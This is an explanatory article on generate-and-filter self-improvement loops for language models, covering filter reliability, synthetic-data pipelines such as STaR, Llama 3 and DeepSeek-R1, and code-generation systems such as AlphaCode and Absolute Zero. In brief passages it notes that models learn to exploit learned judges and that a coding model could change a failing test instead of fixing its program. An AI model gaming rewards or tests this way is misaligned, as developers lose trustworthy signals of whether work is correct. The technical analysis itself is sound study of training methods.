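# Generate-and-filter self-improvement in synthetic data, code generation and theorem proving

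## What a generate-and-filter loop is

A generate-and-filter loop is a way of improving an AI system with its own output. A model produces many candidate answers, programs or proofs, a check filters them, and those that pass either train the next version of the model or guide its next search. Developers use such loops to make synthetic data (training examples written by a model instead of people), to train models that write code, and to train systems that prove theorems. The method is useful where checking is easier than producing. For example, a computer can run a program in a second even if the model gets that program right only once in a hundred attempts. The risk is that a wrong output passes the check and is used in the next round.

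The generator is the model that produces candidates, and the filter is whatever selects which to keep. A round is one pass of generating candidates, filtering them and feeding the kept ones back.

```
one round:
    kept = empty list
    for each task x:
        repeat N times:
            y = output of the generator on x
            if the filter accepts y for x:
                add (x, y) to kept
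    then either
        train the generator on kept
    or
        add kept to an archive that the generator reads next round
```

Corrêa, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs*, ran the training version of this loop on puzzles. They gave Qwen3 4B, a small open language model, 1,000 tasks in each of three planning domains, including the box-pushing game Sokoban. A standard checking program tested whether each plan reached its goal. The researchers discarded the failures, pooled the valid plans with those from earlier rounds, and kept the shortest plan for each task. They then fine-tuned the model on these plans, which means training it further on a small, chosen dataset. After five rounds the model solved about 97 Sokoban tasks on average, up from 33 at the start. The model was tested on the same tasks that had supplied the training plans,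 so the gain may not carry over in full to new puzzles.

### Where the kept outputs go

Training on the kept outputs changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and so affects every later use of the model. A loop can instead leave the weights unchanged and put the kept outputs in the generator's context (the text it reads before answering) or in an archive of selected programs or agents from which it derives later candidates. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction, separating data generation, selection and training from refinement that happens while the model answers.

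The same check can guide a model's retries and provide feedback for training it. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent fixing a reported bug. The agent writes a patch, runs the tests, reads the error messages and tries again, all with fixed weights. Later, its developers collect the successful and failed attempts and train the model on them. Mistakes can spread by either route. A bad entry in a memory store misleads any model that reads it, but an engineer can delete that entry much more easily than undo the effect of a wrong training example on the weights.

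### Kinds of filter

A filter can be a verifier, which runs a fixed external check such as a proof checker or a test suite, or a judge, which is a learned model. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) rank filters by how far their acceptances can be trusted, and observe that reported gains tend to follow the ranking.

Proof checkers are the most reliable filters. Lean, a programming language and proof checker, verifies every step of a proof. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) classes such checkers as oracles, because an accepted proof is correct, and if the checker runs out of time on a good proof, the generator can try again. The guarantee covers only the formal statement. If a model translates a theorem from ordinary language into Lean (autoformalization) and makes a mistake, the checker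 will still accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

Executed tests give a weaker guarantee, because the filter checks a program's results only on chosen inputs. HumanEval is a set of 164 short programming tasks, and a later version, HumanEval+, adds many more tests to the same tasks. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, used the longer suite as the standard of correctness and measured how often wrong programs pass the original tests, an error called a false acceptance. The rate ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, to 31% for the much stronger GPT-4o. Tests can also reject correct programs. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports an audit of one software benchmark that found 28 defects in its checks, of which 24 rejected correct work and two accepted wrong work. In all but one case the auditors had at first blamed the model.

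For a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, the filter can extract the model's final answer and compare it with a stored one. This checks only the final answer, so a solution that reaches the right number by a bad argument also passes. Chen and colleagues note that training sets selected this way do include lucky guesses. The method also requires that somebody has already solved the problem.

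Language-model judges can grade work that has no test or answer key, such as an essay, but their acceptance shows only that another model rated the work well. Iyengar measured eight such judges on answers to MATH-500, a set of competition problems. A judge picked at random accepted 93% of the correct answers and 51% of the wrong ones. Polling judges nine times and taking the majority raised both figures slightly, to about 95% and 53%, because a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Extra judges help only when their mistakes differ. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the same polling cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter.

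The weakest filter is the model's own confidence or, similarly, a majority vote, which keeps the answer that comes up most often among many samples. Both measure only how consistent the model's answers are. If the model's most common answer to a problem is wrong, more samples only make the vote more decisive. Iyengar reports that majority voting over answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, stalled near 43% correct on 128 problems from the MATH benchmark, although the samples included a correct answer for 98% of the problems.

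### How many of the kept outputs are correct

How much damage a false acceptance does depends on how often the generator is right to begin with. Let p be the generator's success rate, a the chance that the filter keeps a correct output, and b the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Of everything the generator produces, a fraction pa is correct and kept, and a fraction (1 − p)b is wrong and kept. The correct share of the kept outputs is therefore

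pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Take a filter that most people would call good, with a = 0.95 and b = 0.05, and run 1,000 outputs through it.

| | p = 0.2 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs | 200 | 10 |
| Correct and kept | 190 | 9.5 |
| Wrong and kept | 40 | 49.5 |
| Correct share of what is kept | 83% | 16% |

The filter is identical in both columns. It multiplies the odds that an output is correct by a/b, which is 19 here, so odds of 1 to 99 improve only to 19 to 99. To get back to 83% correct at p = 0.01, the filter would have to accept only about one in 500 wrong outputs. When b = 0, all accepted outputs are correct at any p, which is why a proof checker can be trusted on theorems that the generator almost never proves. The MATH-500 judges, at the other extreme, have a ratio of about 1.8, which raises a batch from 20% correct to 31%.

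Drawing more samples does not change the share of accepted answers that are correct. Iyengar proves that if a system keeps sampling and submits one accepted answer at random, its chance of being right rises towards this share and no higher. Stroebl and colleagues note that training data selected by an imperfect filter can likewise contain mislabelled examples, whatever the computing budget.

The formula also shows how two findings that seem to conflict can both be true. Stroebl and colleagues found that programs that pass the tests are more often wrong when they come from weaker models. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models pass the tests more often. If a weak model has p = 0.1 and b = 0.015, a strong one has p = 0.9 and b = 0.31, and the tests keep every correct program, then about 12% of the weak model's kept programs are wrong, against 3% of the strong model's. The strong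 model's wrong programs pass more often, but it writes far fewer of them. Because b depends on the generator, it has to be measured again whenever the generator changes.

### Why hard tasks yield little data

A loop can learn from a task only if at least one attempt succeeds. With N independent attempts the chance of that is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

If each attempt succeeds with probability p = 0.2, at least one of ten attempts succeeds 89% of the time. At p = 0.01, the chance falls to just under 10%, and raising it to 95% takes about 300 attempts. For a whole benchmark, researchers report this as pass@k, the share of tasks solved by at least one of k attempts. Pass@1 is therefore the success rate of a single attempt.

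Estimating pass@k from an average success rate gives too high a figure, because some problems are harder than others. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries at each would solve 96% of them, but the measured figure is 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems, and more tries help little on those.

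Harder tasks thus yield fewer correct outputs, and a larger share of the outputs that pass the filter are wrong. From 100 attempts at a task with p = 0.2, the filter from the table keeps, on average, 19 correct outputs and 4 wrong ones. At p = 0.01, it keeps about one correct output and five wrong ones. The filtered data is therefore least reliable on the hard task, where the model has most to learn.

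### Expert iteration

One way round the shortage is to search for good outputs more effectively than by repeated sampling. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced expert iteration for the board game Hex. The expert is a slow tree search that simulates thousands of continuations from a position and concentrates on the moves that do well. The apprentice is a fast neural network that proposes moves without searching. In each round, the apprentice plays against itself to produce positions, the expert finds strong moves in them, and a new apprentice is trained to imitate those moves. The new apprentice then guides the expert's next search towards promising moves.

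The gain per round is limited by how much better the search plays than the network guiding it, and by how closely the next network can match the search. The first gap can be large. In Hex, search guided by a trained network won 97% of games against plain search, while plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56%.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind, 2017) describes AlphaZero, which works on the same principle. Its network outputs a probability for each move and a forecast of the result. Training moves the probabilities towards those the search produced, and the forecast towards the actual outcome of the game, which the rules decide. AlphaZero started from random play and, after training, lost none of 100 chess games against Stockfish, then a world-champion program. Its predecessor,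 AlphaGo Zero, also filtered whole networks, using a new one to generate games only after it beat the best earlier one by a margin of 55%. AlphaZero dropped that step and updated a single network continually.

With language models, the "search" often consists only of drawing several samples and filtering them. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, describe this method, rejection sampling, as drawing several responses to each prompt, keeping those with the highest reward (usually the correct ones), and fine-tuning the model on them. STaR, an influential early method for training models on their own reasoning, is closely related.

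### Training on accepted outputs as reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model tries things, receives a numerical reward and shifts towards whatever earned more. Fine-tuning on accepted outputs is mathematically almost the same, though it looks more like copying from a textbook. Corrêa and colleagues give a short proof.

Let R be 1 for an accepted output and 0 for a rejected one, and let π(y|x) be the probability that the generator gives output y on task x. REINFORCE, a classic reinforcement-learning method, moves the weights in the direction

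(1/N) × the sum over all N samples of R × ∇ log π(y|x),

where ∇ log π(y|x) is the change in the weights that most quickly makes y more likely. Every rejected sample has R = 0 and drops out. If K samples remain, the expression equals K/N times the average of ∇ log π(y|x) over the accepted ones, and that average is exactly the direction in which fine-tuning on them moves the weights. Only the size of the step differs.

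The match is exact when the samples come from the current model and all the accepted ones are kept. It becomes less exact once training has updated the model or older outputs are added. Corrêa and colleagues show that the weight given to each older output then depends on how likely the old model was to produce it compared with the new one. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) shows that when the samples come from another model, fine-tuning on the accepted ones raises a lower bound on the expected reward, so it still works towards the same goal, but indirectly.

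Developers can also use the reward to update the model directly. *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training one family of open models, named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. An automatic check determines the reward for each sampled output, and training continually updates the model using these rewards. The Tulu developers gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Scores rose on the mathematics and instruction-following tests they had targeted, but the average across all their tests did not always rise.

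Many reinforcement-learning methods also use the rejected samples. GRPO, the method behind the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, scores each response against the average for a group of responses to the same prompt, so a wrong answer makes the model less likely to repeat it. Xiong and colleagues compared GRPO with plain rejection sampling on a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model that scored 23.6% across three benchmarks before training. Rejection sampling raised the score to 52.3%, a variant that corrects for slightly outdated samples raised it to 56.1%, and GRPO raised it to 56.3%. Training on accepted samples alone improved the model faster at first, but its outputs quickly lost variety and GRPO overtook it. Neither method learns from a prompt on which every sample fails, because rejection sampling has nothing to keep and in GRPO every response's score equals the group average.

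All these loops are forms of self-improvement, which Yang and colleagues define as repeated gains without continuous human supervision. Self-improvement is recursive when the gains also make the system better at producing further gains, as when a model designs a better filter or training procedure for its successor. In an ordinary generate-and-filter loop, people set the filter and the training procedure in advance, and only the generator or its archive changes.

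## Developers' accounts of synthetic-data pipelines

Developers mostly describe their data pipelines in technical reports that accompany new models. The reports concentrate on post-training, all the training after a model's long first stage of learning to predict text. Most describe some form of rejection sampling, but they differ in which model generates the candidates, which filter chooses among them and which model learns from the ones selected.

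### STaR: filtering by a known answer

An early pipeline of this kind is STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. It needs a large set of questions with known answers, but only a handful of worked solutions. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, ran it on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads a few worked examples, then writes reasoning and an answer for every question.
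2. The filter keeps the reasoning if the final answer matches the known one.
3. Where the model failed, it tries again with the correct answer as a hint. If the new reasoning reaches that answer, it joins the training data without the hint, as though the model had solved the question unaided.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything kept, and the resulting model generates the next round.

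The method uses hints because the basic loop stalls once the model can solve no new training questions. On CommonsenseQA, a five-choice test of everyday knowledge, hints raised the score from 68.8% to 72.5%. When trained on the answers alone, GPT-J scored 60.0% and GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger, scored 73.0%. Hints helped much less on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, where they produced reasoning that passed the filter for only another 0.5% of the training questions. The final model solved 10.7% of the test problems, compared with 5.8% after training on answers alone.

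Matching final answers is an especially lenient filter on multiple-choice questions, because a model that guesses on CommonsenseQA passes about a fifth of the time, whatever its reasoning. The loop eventually retained reasoning for 86.7% of the CommonsenseQA training questions and 28.7% of the GSM8K ones, but the first figure includes an unknown number of lucky guesses. Zelikman and colleagues also tried sampling with more randomness instead of using hints. The model then reached more correct answers through bad reasoning, and training on that reasoning made the model worse.

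### ReST-EM: separating generation from training

In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) report that using hints in early experiments produced many more solutions that had a correct answer but faulty reasoning. Their method, ReST-EM, omits hints and draws more samples. In its Generate step, Google's PaLM 2 models wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems from the MATH training set, and 64 programs for each of 2,342 introductory tasks from APPS, a programming benchmark. The researchers kept math solutions whose answers matched the stored ones and programs that passed the test cases, up to ten per problem so that easy problems would not dominate the data. In the Improve step, they fine-tuned the original model on these solutions and used the resulting model to generate the next batch.

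The letters EM stand for expectation-maximization, a statistical method that alternates between two such steps. Let r(x, y) be 1 if the filter accepts output y on task x and 0 otherwise, and let p_old(y|x) be the probability that the current model writes y. The Generate step draws samples from

q(y|x) = r(x, y) × p_old(y|x) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the current model's chance of passing the filter on that task. This is the model's own distribution with the rejected outputs removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to add to one. The Improve step then chooses weights that make the average of log p_new(y|x) over those samples as high as possible. A new model that matched q exactly would pass the filter every time on the training tasks. However, q gives zero probability to any solution that the old model never writes, so the data from one round contain only solutions already within its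 reach.

On new problems from the MATH test set, accuracy rose by 5.9 percentage points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.3 for a larger one. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and the second round lowered the test score while the training score kept rising. Researchers have examined this pattern more closely in experiments over many rounds.

Singh and colleagues also ran comparisons that larger technical reports seldom include. One round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3% on MATH, while three ordinary rounds gave 41.9%, so regenerating data with the improved model seems to have helped more than just generating more data. But the difference is small, and the researchers lacked the resources to repeat their runs and measure the noise. They also compared training on human-written and model-written solutions, using about 5,000 questions with one solution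 each. The model's solutions worked better, perhaps because they were closer to what the model would write anyway.

### Llama 3: a reward model and executed code

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a much larger pipeline at Meta, with six rounds of post-training. In each round, people compared pairs of model responses, and Meta used their preferences to train a reward model, which scores responses. The best available version of Llama 3 then generated between 10 and 30 responses to each prompt, and the reward model selected one. Meta fine-tuned Llama 3 on the selected responses, other synthetic data and a small amount of human-written text. It then used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses.

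If all 30 responses to a hard question are wrong, a reward model that selects the best one still selects a wrong answer, whereas a pass mark could reject them all. Meta therefore screened the data again, using reward scores and separate grades from Llama 3 itself. The two ratings often differed, and Meta kept any example that scored highly on either. This rule keeps more of the good examples, but it also keeps bad ones that either method overrates.

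A stricter filter can also harm a model by removing too many difficult examples, even if it accepts no wrong answers. Meta used earlier versions of Llama 3 to grade coding answers that a computer could not simply run, with one point for correctness and one for style, and at first kept only answers that earned both. Benchmark scores fell, mainly because the filter had removed a disproportionate number of answers to difficult prompts. Meta then revised some of the answers to the hardest prompts until they passed.

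The most informative part of the account concerns the largest model, with 405 billion parameters. Training it on its own code data did not help and could even make it worse. Meta then introduced execution feedback and built about one million coding dialogues in the following way:

- Llama 3 wrote programming problems inspired by random snippets of existing code, and then wrote solutions to them.
- A parser and a linter, programs that detect syntax errors and suspicious code, checked each solution.
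- Llama 3 wrote unit tests, and a computer ran them against the solution.
- After a failure, the model saw the error messages and tried again. Only dialogues that eventually passed every check entered the training set.

About 20% of the solutions were wrong at first and then corrected. Altogether, Meta used more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, including about 1.2 million on tasks such as explaining and documenting code. Running the code was a less informative test of quality for these tasks, so Meta again used Llama 3 as the filter. Llama 3 described a piece of code, tried to reconstruct the code from its description, and then graded how closely the two versions matched.

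Running its code gave the 405B model information that it could not get by rereading its own work. But the tests were not fully independent, because the same model wrote both the solution and the tests, and a misreading of the problem could appear in both. The model could also respond to a failed test by changing the test instead of the program. The developers acknowledge that these checks only approximate correctness. Their account of the failed first attempt gives no scores, so it does not show how much execution feedback contributed.

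### Self-training and distillation

Meta's smaller models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, improved substantially when trained on data from a larger model. This is distillation, in which a student model learns from the outputs of a different, usually stronger, teacher. In self-training, a model learns from its own filtered outputs. *RepoST* (2025), a method for building coding tasks out of real software projects, supports both. Either the model itself or a stronger one writes candidate functions, and the same filter keeps only those that pass the tests as training data. The resulting datasets look alike, so the two methods are easy to confuse in a report.

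In self-training, any improvement beyond what the model can already do reliably has to come from the filter and the choice of tasks. A distilled student can improve even without a filter, because the teacher's answers are better than its own. Distillation therefore shows that ability can pass from one model to another, but gives little evidence that a model could keep improving without a teacher. When Singh and colleagues compared the two methods directly, the smaller PaLM 2 model did better on mathematics after training on the larger model's solutions than on its own. They think this is because the larger model had solved more of the training questions.

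A developer that describes its pipeline as "self-improvement" may still have used a teacher model, since the definition given by Yang and colleagues allows for teacher models.

### DeepSeek-R1: 800,000 selected examples

The Chinese company DeepSeek combined the two approaches in its reasoning model R1, which it describes in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek started with R1-Zero, a model trained only by reinforcement learning with automatic checks. R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a difficult school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, but its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese.

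To fix this, DeepSeek first had R1-Zero write several solutions to each of a few thousand problems. It kept those with a correct final answer and a readable format, and had its DeepSeek-V3 model tidy the text. Human annotators rewrote some reasoning in a more conversational style and checked further rewrites that a model produced. This small dataset gave R1 its initial style before a round of reinforcement learning.

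The partly trained R1 then wrote several responses to each reasoning prompt, and in the main selection step DeepSeek kept only the correct ones, about 600,000 in all. Fixed rules checked most kinds of answer that had a definite form. For some of the others, DeepSeek-V3 judged the response by comparing it with a reference answer. The developers also threw out reasoning that mixed languages or contained long paragraphs or blocks of code. They added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions, translation and other general tasks, partly reused from the training data for DeepSeek-V3. The exact total was 804,745, of which 395,285 were mathematics and 211,129 were code. After fine-tuning on this mixture, R1 went through a second stage of reinforcement learning.

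DeepSeek put more work into its code tests than Meta describes for Llama 3. Its programming problems came from competition websites that do not publish their test cases, so DeepSeek had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that generated new ones. The developers then ran past submissions known to be correct and discarded any test that these submissions did not pass. From the remaining tests, they chose those that caught submissions known to be wrong. This makes the filter less likely to reject good programs or accept bad ones, and it uses evidence from outside the model.

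The choice of filter also depended on the stage of training. DeepSeek refused to use learned judges during reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks because models learn to exploit them, but it used DeepSeek-V3 as a judge to select fine-tuning data. These decisions are compatible because V3 was given a reference answer, and a single round of selection gives a model far less chance to exploit a judge's weaknesses than thousands of updates do.

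This pipeline is only partly self-training. R1 was trained on its own accepted reasoning, but DeepSeek-V3 also supplied examples, rewrote text and judged answers. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek-V3 had itself been trained on reasoning data from an internal version of R1, and on general answers that DeepSeek-V2.5 wrote and human annotators checked. DeepSeek also used R1 to train smaller models, which is ordinary distillation.

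Other developers adopted the recipe. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on post-training, calls R1 the clearest documentation of how to train a reasoning model, and lists Alibaba's larger Qwen 3 models and Xiaomi's MiMo 7B as following the same recipe. This is good evidence that developers found the recipe useful, but not that every stage was necessary.

### Reports from late 2025 and 2026

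More recent reports show both approaches in use. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026) describes a clear case of self-training, in a model that interprets images for agents acting in the physical world. After a first stage of reinforcement learning, the model wrote four candidate lines of reasoning for each question. The developers filtered these on three criteria and used the retained candidates to train a fresh copy of the pre-trained model, which then went through a second stage of reinforcement learning. To guard against lucky guesses, one criterion favoured questions on which the retained candidates agreed with one another. Like majority voting, this can miss mistakes that the model makes consistently.

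*Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, relies on distillation for much of its reasoning data. Its developers collected prompts and existing answers from open datasets. Where the reasoning in one dataset was incomplete, they generated a full version with QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model. From another, they took only answers that its creators had already verified. Before training their 32-billion-parameter model, they also removed irrelevant prompts and responses that gave the identity of another model.

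Filters of that last kind are common in distillation and don't check correctness, so data described as "filtered" may contain answers that nobody has checked. *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026) describes training data for agents that work through a computer's command line, with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the teacher. The developers removed prompts that shared any run of 14 words or word fragments with the benchmark they planned to use. They also removed responses that revealed the teacher's identity or contained Chinese characters. Where tests existed, they also tried keeping only the attempts that passed.

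*Marathoner* (2026) describes a project on agents for very long tasks. Kimi K3, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three agent programs: Claude Code, Codex and OpenClaw. The developers kept 40,820 successful attempts and trained Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, on them. If Kimi K3 made one attempt per task in each program, about 26% of its 159,000 attempts passed.

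Some of the attempts that pass a filter may be wrong, so the survival rate does not measure the accuracy of the kept data. Suppose that a filter keeps 95% of correct attempts and 26% of all attempts. If it keeps 5% of wrong attempts, about 85% of the kept data are correct. If it keeps 15% of them, only about half are. Counts of kept examples are therefore hard to interpret unless the developers also measure how often the filter accepts wrong attempts.

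DeepSeek combined the two approaches in a new way for its V4 models. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company first trained separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding and agent work, with fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning. It then merged more than ten of them into a single model, the student, by on-policy distillation. The student writes its own answers, and at each point a relevant specialist supplies the probability it would have given to every possible next token, or word fragment. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. This step doesn't need to filter out poor answers, because the student can learn from the specialist's probabilities even on those. The filtering happens earlier, while the specialists train.

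DeepSeek uses rules and test cases to reward the specialists on tasks with checkable answers. For other tasks, it replaced the usual separate reward model with the model in training, which grades responses against written criteria and is also trained to grade. DeepSeek's developers argue that the model's reasoning ability makes its scores robust and reduces the need for human labels. However, its grades are less independent than a separate model's would be, since a gap in its knowledge can affect both an answer and its grade.

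| Report | What is generated | Filter | Reported quantity | Who learns from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Olmo 3* | Missing reasoning, by QwQ-32B | Removal of irrelevant prompts and wrong identities; one source already verified | About 105,000 examples from the verified source | A different developer's model |
| *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* | Reasoning, by the model after reinforcement learning | Three criteria, including agreement between samples | Four candidates per question | A fresh copy of the same model |
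| *DeepSeek-V4* | Answers by the student, with probabilities from specialists | Rules, tests or the model's own grades, while the specialists train | More than ten specialists | A single model that combines the specialists |
| *Marathoner* | Attempts at agent tasks, by Kimi K3 | Reward for completing the task | 40,820 attempts kept, about 26% | A smaller model from a different developer |

### Attributing the gains

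Reports like these are good evidence that a pipeline was used and of its scale. *K2-Horizon* (2026), from the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, describes a family of six open models. The team generated about 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pre-training alone, which shows that synthetic data is now used well beyond post-training. For the largest model, the team also trained five specialists by reinforcement learning, with a verifier scoring the outcome of each task, and merged their weights.

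Identifying the cause of a model's performance is much harder. The largest K2-Horizon model ranks first or second on most coding and agent benchmarks against four open models released at about the same time. Those models differ from it in size, design, training data and computing budget, so the ranking cannot show what the synthetic data contributed. DeepSeek-R1 presents the same difficulty because it was fine-tuned on 800,000 examples between two rounds of reinforcement learning, and its final score reflects all three stages.

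To measure a filter's effect, developers have to train the same model with and without it. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) reports such a test on GLM-4.6, an open model that averaged 0.405 across five benchmarks before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on its own unfiltered attempts cut the average to 0.205, while fine-tuning on filtered attempts raised it to 0.421. Most of the filter's benefit in this case came from preventing the drop, and comparing only the scores before and after the full pipeline would have missed this.

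Chen and colleagues point out that outsiders can observe practice inside the leading laboratories only through what those laboratories choose to publish, so the evidence is thinnest for the most advanced systems. The K2 Team has gone further than most by releasing its training data, 380 checkpoints (versions of the models saved during training) and the code for its data pipelines. This allows other researchers to remove one component, retrain one of the smaller models and measure the effect.

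## Reported systems that learn to program from executed code

A computer can label a program as a pass or a fail by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the results with the expected ones, without anyone reading the program. Each label usually takes only seconds of computing, so developers can sort very large numbers of model-written programs this way, as Meta did for much of Llama 3's code data. In some research systems, the model invents the tasks as well as the solutions.

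### One task through the loop

Suppose the task is to write a Python function, second_largest, that returns the second-largest distinct value in a list. The task comes with three tests:

```
second_largest([4, 9, 7])      should return 7
second_largest([1, 2])         should return 1
second_largest([5, 3, 8, 6])   should return 6
```

The generator writes four programs, and the computer runs each of them on the three lists.

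| Program | Code | Results | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | `sorted(set(xs))[-2]` | 7, 1, 6 | Pass |
| B | `sorted(xs)[-2]` | 7, 1, 6 | Pass |
| C | `sorted(xs)[1]` | 7, 2, 5 | Fail |
| D | `xs[-1]` | 7, 2, 6 | Fail |

Program A removes repeated values, sorts the rest and returns the second from the end. Program B does the same without removing repeats. It passes the tests because none of them contains a repeated value, but given [9, 9, 4] it returns 9 instead of 4.

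Rejection sampling would keep A and B for fine-tuning and discard the other two. GRPO would give A and B a reward of 1 against a group average of 0.5, making both more likely. With either method, the model learns the mistake in B along with the correct solution in A, and it will probably write more programs like B in the next round. A fourth test on [9, 9, 4] would prevent this, and under GRPO it would also make B less likely.

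### AlphaCode: millions of programs, ten submissions

DeepMind's AlphaCode, a system for programming competitions, ran programs against tests on a very large scale. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained models of up to 41 billion parameters on public code and then on human submissions to past contests. Each contest problem includes one or two example tests, and the organisers judge submissions on further, hidden tests. AlphaCode could write millions of programs for a single problem, half in Python and half in C++. Its prompts included randomly chosen topic and difficulty labels to make the programs more varied.

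About 99% of the programs failed the example tests. For roughly a tenth of the problems no program passed, but for many others tens of thousands did, and AlphaCode could submit only ten. A separate model therefore wrote extra test inputs, without correct outputs. AlphaCode grouped the programs that behaved alike on these inputs and submitted one from each group, starting with the largest. This is a kind of majority vote, which works when correct programs all behave the same way and wrong ones differ from one another.

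AlphaCode solved 34.2% of the held-out problems with ten submissions per problem. It ranked in the top 54.3% on average in simulated entries to ten contests on the Codeforces website. Li and colleagues did not train the model on the programs that passed the filter, so AlphaCode had the generator and filter of a self-improvement loop but not the feedback.

The project also measured how often wrong programs pass the tests. The researchers took 50 problems that one of their models had apparently solved and read one accepted program for each. With the roughly 12 tests per problem available online, 62% of the accepted programs were wrong. The researchers then made small changes to existing test inputs, such as raising a number by one, and kept a changed input only if 30 correct human solutions all gave the same output. They also dropped evaluation problems that still had too few tests. With about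 204 tests per problem, 4% of the accepted programs (two of 50) were wrong, though with so small a sample the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%. Another 42% of the accepted programs gave correct results but ran too slowly for a contest.

The same method showed that 60% of accepted programs were wrong on APPS and 30% were wrong on HumanEval. Singh and colleagues later used APPS for ReST-EM. Both figures are percentages of accepted programs, whereas Iyengar's HumanEval figures give the percentage of wrong programs that pass.

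### Puzzles that a model writes for itself

AlphaCode depended on human-written problems. Haluptzok, Bowers and Kalai (2022), in *Language Models Can Teach Themselves to Program Better*, had models write the problems too, as programming puzzles. A puzzle is a function f that returns True for a correct answer, and a solution is a program g that produces such an answer. In one model-written puzzle, f(c) checks whether c + 50000 equals 174653, and the solution returns 174653 − 50000. Because f fully defines the problem, incomplete tests cannot let a wrong answer through. However, a puzzle with a verified solution can still be useless for training the model.

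Each round had four steps:

1. The model read a random selection of human-written puzzles, without solutions, and wrote new ones. The researchers removed duplicates, broken puzzles and those with trivial answers, which eliminated about half.
2. The model made 128 attempts at each remaining puzzle.
3. A Python interpreter ran every attempt with a one-second limit. The researchers kept up to eight correct solutions per puzzle, choosing the shortest.
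4. They fine-tuned the model on the puzzles and their solutions.

They tested the results on 228 human-written puzzles, using GPT-Neo (a family of small open models) and OpenAI's stronger Codex. The table shows pass@100 for the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo.

| Data used to fine-tune GPT-Neo 2.7B | Pass@100 |
|---|---|
| None | 7.5% |
| 635 checked solutions to human-written puzzles | 10.5% |
| 1 million checked pairs from GPT-Neo 125M | 15.4% |
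| 1 million checked pairs from GPT-Neo 2.7B itself | 20.6% |
| 1 million unchecked pairs from Codex | 21.5% |
| 1 million checked pairs from Codex | 38.2% |

The two Codex rows give the clearest evidence that filtering helps. They use the same teacher and the same number of examples, but checking the solutions raised the score by 16.7 percentage points. The 125M row also supports this, since checked data from a model about one-twentieth the size doubled the larger model's score. The stronger teacher mattered too, because its unchecked data did about as well as the smaller model's own checked data.

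The GPT-Neo models improved a great deal with 25,000 pairs in the first round of the loop, but only a little with a million in the second. Haluptzok and colleagues then stopped because of the cost.

### Absolute Zero: setting tasks at the right difficulty

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) added a reward that the puzzle loop lacked, for setting tasks from which the model can learn. One language model acts as both a proposer, which invents tasks, and a solver, which attempts them. A Python executor checks the tasks and the solutions.

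Every task uses a program, an input and the program's output for that input. For example, a program that doubles a number and adds one gives the output 7 for the input 3. In a deduction task, the solver sees the program and the input and has to predict the output. In an abduction task, it sees the program and the output and has to find an input that produces that output. In an induction task, it sees several input-output pairs and a short description and has to write the program.

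For deduction and abduction, the proposer supplies a program and an input, and the executor runs the program on the input to get the output. It rejects programs that crash, use certain risky packages or give different results when run twice. Valid tasks are stored, and before writing new ones, the proposer reads a sample of them and is told to make something different. The process began with a single program that returns its input unchanged.

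The solver earns 1 for a correct answer. To score the proposer, the system has the solver attempt the task several times and calculates its success rate, s. The proposer's reward is

- 0 if s = 0 or s = 1,
- 1 − s otherwise.

A task that the solver completes in one of four attempts receives a reward of 0.75, and one it completes in three of four receives 0.25. Tasks that the solver always or never completes receive no reward. Badly formatted or invalid responses receive penalties, and reinforcement learning updates the shared model on both roles together.

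Running the code shows exactly whether an answer to a deduction or abduction task is correct. An induction task has the same weakness as second_largest, because a wrong program may fit every example. To make this less likely, the solver sees only half of the input-output pairs, and its program must also reproduce the hidden half.

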